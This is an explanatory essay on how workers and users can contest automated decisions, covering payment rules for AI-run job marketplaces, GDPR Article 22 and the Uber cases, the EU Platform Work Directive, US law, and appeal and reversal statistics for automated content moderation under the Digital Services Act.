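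The law also has something close to automatic release. A client that wants to pay less than the sum due on a bill must send a notice by a deadline, stating what it thinks it owes and why. If it misses the deadline, it must pay the full sum, whatever the work was worth. Contractors can enforce this through what the industry calls "smash-and-grab" adjudications, which 63% of respondents named among the most common claims.

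The client may then start a second adjudication over the true value of the work, but it has to pay first. In *Henry Construction Projects v Alu-Fix* (2023), a party that had not paid started the second adjudication while the first was still running. It argued for an exception because the validity of its notice was genuinely in dispute. The judge saw the attraction of an exception but refused to make one, because it would weaken a law meant to keep cash flowing to contractors.

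An AI payer would rarely miss such a deadline, so for a marketplace the more useful part of the rule is what the notice must contain. If the payer had to state how much of the fee it admits owing, the marketplace could release that amount at once. The photographer might receive $70 immediately and dispute only the remaining $30.

Nazzini and Godhe show that most losers comply, though they don't report how often each side wins. Of the respondents, 52% said that none of the year's adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration, and another 18% put the share below 5%. Losers may have complied because the decisions were good, or because they couldn't face paying for a second proceeding. When losers refused to pay, judges usually made them. Of 219 reported court judgments on enforcement since October 2011, 77% enforced the adjudicator's decision in full, 3% enforced part of it and 20%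 refused to enforce it.

The process is much too expensive for small jobs. The median respondent put adjudicators' typical fees at £12,001 to £14,000 per case, and only 4% said that claims below £25,000 were the most common. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors offers a cheaper procedure for claims under £20,000, with a decision within 14 days, no site visits and a £1,000 cap on costs, but only about 2% of its 1,340 cases used it. If the loser pays the full £1,000, a contractor claiming £20,000 needs a better than 5% chance of winning for the claim to be worthwhile, while a worker claiming £15 would need a 98.5% chance. Marketplaces can copy the order of payment and the deadlines, but they need a far cheaper adjudicator.

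### Does paying first invite bad work?

If clients pay on delivery, a worker could send a blank file and keep the money. Even if the payer later proves its case, there may be nothing left to recover. The same problem arises in construction, where 18% of survey respondents had taken part in an adjudication started by an insolvent party in the past year. If the client has its own claim against an insolvent contractor, courts enforce the adjudicator's decision only in narrow circumstances, and the contractor has to give clear security. On a marketplace, the equivalent risk is that a worker withdraws the money and abandons the account.

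One answer is clawback, in which the payer recovers the fee from the worker's later earnings. It works only if the worker has later earnings. A clawback also needs the same review as a rejection, because a payer that could deduct money whenever its AI judge reversed a decision would again be deciding its own case.

Ratings and random checks can deter workers who might otherwise disappear. Suppose good photographs cost the photographer $60 worth of time and blank files cost nothing. The payer inspects 10% of submissions and reclaims the $100 whenever it finds blank files. Cheating then saves $60 and costs only $10 on average. Cheating stops being profitable only if getting caught also costs the photographer at least $500 in future work, since 10% of $600 is $60. A well-rated freelancer could easily lose that much, but someone with a new account could not. If the payer inspected half of the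 newcomer's submissions, a loss of $20 in future work would be enough.

A marketplace could pay established workers on delivery, and use escrow and frequent checks for new ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly proposes limiting the value of each transaction for agents that are not yet well trusted. It also warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A worker could earn an excellent rating on fifty $5 errands and then send blank files for a $500 job, so the limit should depend on the size of the jobs a worker has completed as well as their number.

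For the smallest jobs, paying first may be cheap even if the payer never recovers anything. If one submission in ten is bad, paying for all of them wastes an average of 50 cents per $5 errand, which is probably less than a person would charge to look at the photograph. The payer would still need to check a few submissions at random, because the share of bad ones might rise once workers realised that nobody was checking.

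## Legal rights to reasons and to human review

KlawWorker promises workers a human review in its terms, while Abba Baba's terms allow no appeal. Some laws give workers rights that a marketplace's terms can't take away. One of the broadest is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

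Suppose a marketplace's AI judge rejects a photographer's pictures and closes the account, and no employee looks at the case. That probably meets both conditions of Article 22. The marketplace would have to show that it needs to decide this way to carry out the contract, and the photographer could still insist that a person reconsider. But if an employee glances at the pictures and agrees with the AI, the marketplace may argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply.

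In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decision to close several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. In related judgments on the same day, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain other automated decisions, including how Uber allocated rides and how Ola scored drivers for the likelihood of fraud. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

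In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how the score worked.

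The same reasoning could apply to the vendor of an AI judge. If a payer refuses payment whenever the vendor's score is below 70, a court might well find that the vendor made the decision. The worker could then demand an explanation from the vendor, even without a contract between them.

### What a worker can find out and correct

An organisation that makes Article 22 decisions must tell people so when it collects their data, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They can ask for this information again later, normally for free. The organisation has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex.

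The Court of Justice explained what makes such information meaningful in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the credit agency could explain how far different data would have changed the result. A photographer whose pictures scored 70 against a pass mark of 75 could learn, for example, that white backgrounds would have raised the score to 100.

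Companies that use AI judges will often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the same ruling, a company that makes this claim must hand the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

A freelancer may have more success requesting their own data. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. An AI judge's comments on a translation would seem to be the translator's personal data too. The right to request this data doesn't depend on Article 22, so it applies even if a person made the final decision. The comments could give a worker who was told only "task not completed" specific criticisms to answer.

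The right to correct personal data is narrower. The court said that Nowak could not use it to change wrong answers after the exam, although he could object if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's. By the same logic, a photographer could correct a record that gives the size of a 3000-pixel image as 800 pixels, but would find it much harder to correct an opinion that the background is distracting.

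A worker who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can also claim compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not justify compensation, but the damage need not be serious. If an AI unlawfully rejected a $100 job without human review, the worker would presumably have to show that a lawful review would have accepted the work to recover the fee. A worker who submitted blank files would have lost the fee even with a human reviewer.

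### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for informing drivers badly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

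Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. It temporarily blocked a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that the driver accepted without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. CNIL explains that the decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money. This applied to temporary blocks too, so a worker can have a claim under Article 22 without permanently losing an income. The authority also found that Uber breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR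 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes the most serious finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. Uber's records from the time should help to establish whether a person acted before an account closed.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of five years and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) reports Uber's complaint that the authority examined old policies. That is a fair description of the policies, and the authority agrees that Uber has stopped the violations.

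Uber's €825 million fine was 46% of the maximum of about €1.78 billion (4% of its worldwide turnover), according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed and may never pay the full amount. No court had given a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026. PPC Land cites an analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

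None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A driver who lost a week's income in 2019 will have waited more than seven years and still need to win a separate case.

### The Platform Work Directive

A newer EU law deals directly with refused payments. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through online platforms. Its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees, and apply to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere.

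The directive's rules on explanations and review also apply to decisions that an automated system only supports. A platform therefore can't avoid them by having an employee click "approve" after the AI has made its recommendation. Articles 9 and 11 set out what the platform owes the worker, and when:

| When | What the platform owes |
|---|---|
| By the first working day | Written information about the automated systems that directly affect the worker, including the grounds for refusing payment |
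| Without undue delay after a decision | An explanation, and access to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it |
| By the date the decision takes effect | Written reasons for refusing payment or for restricting, suspending or closing an account |
| Within two weeks of a request for review | A precise written reply that gives the grounds for the answer |
| Within two weeks of the decision | Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or compensation if correction is impossible |

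The last two deadlines can conflict because the first runs from the worker's request and the second from the platform's decision. A worker who requests a review ten days after a rejection may receive the reply on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake. National laws could fix this by counting the second period from the request too.

Under Article 10, only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. The article does not mention refusing payment for a single job, so an AI can probably still reject the photographer's pictures, as long as the platform gives written reasons and answers a request for review.

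Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems, with the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority, a protection that could matter a great deal if every reversal costs the platform money. The review can remain internal, but Article 18 requires governments to provide access to impartial dispute resolution as well. Article 21 lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, and a worker could obtain the AI judge's prompt and pass mark this way.

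**Who can use these rights.** The directive covers platforms that organise work as an essential part of their service and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A site that only displays advertisements would probably fall outside it. RentAHuman would find it harder to argue that it is exempt, because it matches agents with workers and arranges escrow. But the duties fall on the platform, so if a client's own agent rejects the photographs, the platform may reply that it made no decision. The worker might have to wait until the platform's administrator rules on the dispute, then show that an automated system supported the ruling.

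Article 11 also excludes "business users", which another EU law defines as people or companies that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform as part of their trade. A photographer who sells family portraits through a marketplace may therefore have no right to a review under the directive, while one who photographs products for companies keeps that right. That would be odd, since the portrait photographer may depend just as heavily on the platform.

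EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Haász (2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, although Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

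In countries that are late in adopting the directive, workers generally can't enforce it against a private company, because an EU directive binds governments. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a worker may be able to claim compensation from the government for losses that the delay caused. The Court of Justice can also fine late countries, as it did in 2025, when it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers. A photographer in Milan can now seek written reasons and a two-week review under national law, while one in Berlin still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

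### The AI Act and the proposed change to Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, which applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses under the Act include evaluating people's performance at work, marking students and watching them during exams.

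Article 86 is broader than Article 22 because it can apply even if a human made the final decision. But it doesn't give the worker a right to a review. It also adds nothing where other EU law already provides the same right to an explanation, as the Platform Work Directive often will.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed. It is in a different chapter of the Act, so a worker could argue that it already applies, but a company could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Until a court decides, a worker who wants an explanation should also request it under the GDPR.

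Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the individual right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land explains that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would remove the photographer's best argument against a marketplace that says it needs an AI to close accounts.

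The national governments seem less keen to change Article 22's structure. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

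### Britain keeps the review and relaxes the ban

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by computer alone without relying on one of the three exceptions. The old limits largely remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

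In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. A British ride-hailing company could automate suspensions like Uber's, as long as it told drivers and had a person reconsider the case when they asked.

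Britain has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, so a freelancer whose work an AI rejects has no general right to written reasons by a fixed date. How they can claim payment depends on their legal status. People who qualify as "workers", a status the Supreme Court recognised for Uber drivers in 2021, can claim unpaid wages in an employment tribunal without paying a fee. Freelancers in business on their own account have to use the ordinary courts, which charge a fee.

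### Piecemeal protection in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. An American's rights depend on who is paying, where the work is done and how much money is at stake.

Government employees may have a constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure before the state takes away something that belongs to them. Houston's teachers relied on this right in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated them with software that compared their pupils' test results with predicted results, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score.

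The judge ruled that the due process claim could go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, since recalculating one teacher's score could change the others. The judge did not think the company should have to reveal its secrets, but thought that if a fair procedure was impossible without them, the district should stop using the scores to dismiss people. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

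The constitutional right doesn't bind private companies, so a freelancer can't use the Houston ruling against a marketplace. Some states and cities have laws that protect freelancers' pay instead. New York's law covers contracts worth at least $800, Illinois's at least $500 and California's at least $250. Under all three, the combined value of a freelancer's jobs for one client over 120 days counts toward the minimum. They require a written contract and payment by the agreed date, or within 30 days of completion if the contract gives no date. A client who doesn't pay may owe up to double the fee in damages.

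A single $100 photography job falls below all three thresholds. Three such jobs for the same client would meet California's, but if an AI agent posts them under several names, the freelancer could have difficulty proving that the client was the same. These laws don't require a human to check the work. If the payer says the pictures failed the criteria, the freelancer still has to show that the job was complete.

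Other laws protect workers from losing their accounts. Since January 2025, Seattle has required large app companies to give most workers 14 days' notice before deactivating their accounts, along with the reasons and the records behind the decision. Workers can challenge the deactivation, and someone with the authority to reinstate them must respond. Colorado and Minnesota also have rules on deactivating ride-hailing drivers' accounts. These laws don't help a worker who loses the fee for one job but keeps the account.

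From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations are due to cover larger businesses that use software in place of human judgement for important decisions, including what they pay for each assignment. These businesses will have to give notice, explain their decisions on request, and let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a qualified human. No court has yet decided whether refusing to pay for one rejected job counts as a decision about pay.

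### Should people have a right to contest AI?

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a general American right of this kind in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). Most American proposals at the time focused on checking AI systems before release and managing their overall risks. Kaminski and Urban supported that work but thought it was not enough. An audit might show that an AI judge is right about 95% of photographs, but that does not help a photographer whose picture is in the other 5%.

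Kaminski and Urban base the right on the theory behind due process. A person who can respond to a decision may correct a mistake, and hearing them also shows respect. Kaminski and Urban see no good reason to limit these benefits to government decisions, when private companies now use AI for loans and other decisions that can matter as much.

Much of their article concerns what the right should look like. A law can set precise rules or a loose standard, and it can cover only procedure or also establish when the person should win. Article 22 is a loose standard that mostly concerns procedure. It gives people the right to contest a decision, but sets no deadline for the review and no test for when the decision should change. American law on credit card billing errors is much more precise. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company generally can't collect the disputed amount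 while it investigates. A freelancer whose work was rejected would probably gain more from rules like these than from a broad promise of fairness.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) argues against such a right because people also make mistakes and have biases, so replacing a machine's decision with a person's may not help. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This is a good argument against having humans make every decision from the start, but a weaker one against letting people contest decisions. Even a well-calibrated judge will sometimes reject a good picture because a font is missing or a photograph failed to load, and the person who made the picture is often the first to know.

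Cost is a harder problem, because a human review can cost more than a small errand pays. A law could let platforms handle very small disputes more cheaply, perhaps by paying out automatically on the first complaint and reviewing repeated ones. The cost objection is weak for account closures, because a driver may lose weeks of income and the review costs the same as one for a small errand.

Another objection is that few people will use the right, but a right can be effective without widespread use. Nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know that they could demand human intervention in an automated decision, according to a survey by the Dutch regulator, as described by PPC Land. Even those who know may not have the time or expertise to use an explanation. Still, the Uber case began when drivers requested their data with help from a specialist group, and it led to three fines.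 If the French drivers had needed to bring their cases individually, the Dutch authority might never have examined the system.

Some evidence suggests that contesting these decisions is worthwhile. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But it includes deactivated workers who never appealed, so it avoids the main weakness of an overturn rate, which covers only appealed decisions.

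A company can also meet the duty with a token review, in which an employee confirms whatever the AI decided. To prevent this, the Dutch regulator's draft guidance from 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it. The Platform Work Directive goes further by protecting reviewers from dismissal. Neither guarantees that reviewers will notice the AI's mistakes.

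### Does one rejected job count?

For a freelancer, the biggest uncertainty in Article 22 is whether a single rejected job has a significant enough effect for the article to apply. Uber's drivers lost access to all their work on the platform, but a photographer whose pictures an AI rejects may lose $100 and be able to accept another job the same afternoon.

The photographer's best argument is that the rejection has a legal effect, in which case even a small effect may be enough. Under the contract, acceptance creates a right to the fee, so rejection by an AI denies the worker that right. The Amsterdam District Court accepted a similar argument in 2021. Ola's software automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings for certain trips, and the court treated the deductions as Article 22 decisions because they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. The ruling came from a lower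 court and concerned money that drivers had otherwise earned, but a rejected job has much the same result for the worker.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case also gives slight support for applying Article 22 to decisions about small sums, since it concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, less than many errands pay. But the Court of Justice was explaining what information the customer could demand, and did not decide how small an effect can be before Article 22 stops applying.

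The payer can cite guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018. Its examples of similarly significant effects include losing access to credit, health care, a job or a university place, and it gives weight to effects that are lasting or exclude people. A lost $15 fee looks minor beside these. The payer could also argue that rejecting work that failed the criteria has no legal effect, because the worker had no right to the money. But this assumes the AI judged the work correctly, which is what the worker wants a reviewer to check.

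Whether Article 22 applies may depend on how rejections affect a worker's later work. If one rejection lowers a worker's approval rate from 99% to 98% and makes them ineligible for better-paid tasks, they lose much more than the fee. The same is true if an AI judge rejects 30 of a worker's jobs in a month, even if each was worth only $15. A worker who wants to rely on Article 22 should therefore keep a record of every rejection and of any tasks that became unavailable afterwards.

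The GDPR exempts people who use data for purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover a private customer whose AI agent hires a worker for a birthday errand. In that case, unless the marketplace took part in the decision about the work, the worker could rely only on the contract with the customer and any review the marketplace chose to offer.

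## What appeals against automated content moderation show

Social media moderation is much better documented than AI rejection of freelancers' work, for which few public records exist. Platforms use software to judge posts, videos and accounts, and EU law requires them to publish how many people appeal and how often they win. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million notices of such decisions, which eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025.

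In content moderation, the AI judge is an auditor. A false rejection removes a permitted post, and a false acceptance leaves up one that breaks the rules. Most people who lose a post lose no money, but some earn their living from their videos and lose that income when their account is closed, much as drivers did when Uber blocked them.

### Three steps in the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Suppose software removes a video by someone who lives on YouTube advertising income.

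Under Article 17 of the Act, YouTube must first give the creator "a clear and specific statement of reasons", which must also mention any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The same duty applies if YouTube demonetises the creator, meaning it stops sharing advertising income with them.

The creator can then ask for an internal review, an appeal heard by the organisation that made the decision. Article 20 makes this review free and gives people at least six months to complain. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

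That may still not entitle the creator to have a person watch the video. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, published an argument that staff could supervise the system as a whole without examining every complaint, and that checking each one might take an enormous amount of labour.

Article 21 adds an external appeal, heard by a body that is independent of the platform and certified by a national regulator. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the body's fee even when the platform wins, so the problem of Upwork's $291 fee doesn't arise. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the body's decisions aren't binding.

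### How much of the judging is automatic

TikTok relies on automation more than most platforms. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The company had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

The other platforms are harder to compare because their records conflict. They file each statement of reasons in a public database and also publish reports with totals twice a year. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, even though it dated practically all of them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

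The totals conflict too. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against content for breaking its terms, but the database held only 170,000. Facebook's two figures were within 7% of each other. So a user may receive a notice that appears in one record but not the other, and an outsider can't calculate a reliable error rate by dividing one source's reversals by the other's decisions.

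### Appeals to the platform itself

Users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the most recent half-year, the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the official reports for that period, counts 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, and the companies at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes.

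The table sets complaints beside the actions that each platform reported taking on its own initiative in the same six months.

| Platform | Actions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% |

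Most people whose content a platform acts against never complain. Even fewer complained than the fourth column suggests, because some complaints are about other decisions, such as leaving up a reported post.

TikTok's figures also suggest that the 97.6% precision it reported for its software is optimistic. That precision means that 2.4% of the posts its systems flagged had broken no rule. But the 7.1 million decisions TikTok reversed equal 2.8% of its reported actions, and that doesn't include mistakes nobody appealed. The two percentages cover somewhat different decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove the precision figure wrong.

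YouTube's low reversal rate may mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it receives more unfounded complaints. The Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so some of the people it suspended may have had valid complaints.

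Online shops reverse their decisions far more often. Amazon did so in 67.1% of complaints and the fashion retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. Many of these complaints probably came from sellers whose products had been taken off sale. Sellers have money at stake and can often send a missing document, so their complaints resemble a freelancer's more than most disputes about posts do.

Having a person look at every complaint would take less work than it might seem. TikTok had about 3,670 moderators for the EU in late 2025, so its 15.4 million complaints came to roughly 33 per moderator per working day. At two minutes each, these would take a moderator a little over an hour a day. That would be possible, though difficult cases would take longer and the moderators have other duties.

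Faster reviews aren't necessarily better. *Rights without reach* (2025), a report by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, covers 301 posts that HateAid reported to platforms because its lawyers considered them very likely to be illegal. HateAid filed 134 complaints when platforms refused to act. In 2024 Instagram took more than a week to answer 32% of complaints, and a third of all complaints against its refusals to remove posts succeeded. In 2025 it answered 93% within three days, and none succeeded. The sample is small, HateAid chose the posts, and Instagram's owner, Meta, had relaxed its rules in January 2025. But the law on illegal content had not changed, so the relaxed rules can't justify refusing to remove illegal posts.

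### What happens when an outside body decides

Very few disputes go beyond a service's internal complaint process. The largest services reported 14,989 cases before outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens to such cases. The Centre handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes and could take about 12,400 of them. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks the platform's decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. By the end of March it had issued about 10,300 decisions, which took an average of 65 days each.

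It reviewed the content in 2,907 of those cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The other 7,378 were default decisions, in which nobody established whether the platform had been right.

| Subject of the dispute | Reviewed on the merits | Platform overturned on the merits | Decided by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Post left up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
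| Suspended account | under 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

The middle row provides evidence about false acceptances, which workers' appeals can't. The sample isn't random, because about half of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that look for hate speech and chose posts they expected to win on. The 35% for accounts is even weaker evidence. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the cases it could document may have been the ones in which it had the best evidence.

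Platforms give several reasons for sending nothing. Some say they can't find the content. YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later removed this obstacle by agreeing on how to share data, and YouTube began sending cases.

A default win may change nothing for the user. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week. It lacks consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions. Of the more than 1,000 decisions it sent to platforms on the three organisations' cases, it knows of only a handful that they carried out. In one successful case, a Czech photographer had blurred the nipples in an artistic nude, as Facebook's rules require, but Facebook removed the picture anyway. The photographer complained to the Centre in December 2025,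 and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, tracks compliance more closely. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that TikTok handled the disputed content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% at Meta. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but that doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and Meta.

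User Rights also shows the platform the user's argument before ruling. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform then corrected its decision without waiting for a ruling. This settled more than half of the cases at one platform and about 2% at another. A marketplace could easily add this step, since it only requires the payer to read the worker's answer.

User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information in cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. This is a reason to distrust any single success rate for outside bodies. The Commission reports that these bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The platforms themselves reported 85.5% for the second half, across more services. Platforms may have made worse decisions or may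 just have sent less evidence, and the totals don't show which.

### YouTube's accidental experiment in 2020

All of these figures describe systems that were already automated. In 2020 the pandemic allowed a comparison between more and less human checking on one platform. In March, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos before a person had looked at them. It announced beforehand that it expected more mistakes. YouTube's transparency reports give the results:

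| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The additional removals seem to have been mistaken more often than the averages suggest. Appeals rose by about 159,000 from the previous quarter, and reinstatements rose by about 120,000. If the usual volume of removals led to as many appeals and reinstatements as in the previous quarter, about three-quarters of the appeals against the additional removals succeeded.

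The overturn rate is more informative here than usual because the platform, the rules and most of the users stayed the same. The comparison is still imperfect, because people in lockdown may have uploaded different videos, YouTube put extra staff on appeals, and the first quarter already included about two weeks of the new arrangement.

The share of removals that people appealed hardly moved, from 2.7% to 2.9%, but successful appeals rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per 100 removals, while unsuccessful ones fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Anyone tracking only the overall appeal rate would have missed this change. Unsuccessful appeals may have fallen because YouTube mostly stopped giving strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, so people with weak cases had less to gain from appealing.

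YouTube had chosen to err on the side of removal, particularly for violent extremism and child safety. That can be defensible when leaving a harmful video up could hurt a child, just as a translation whose errors could be dangerous needs a high threshold for acceptance. By September 2020 the company was giving human reviewers more of the work again.

### Banned accounts and lost income

Platforms have since taken different approaches. TikTok has cut its number of human moderators by about 41% since October 2024. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a more targeted use of automation and fewer mistakes, and includes the company's first worldwide figures on how precise its enforcement is.

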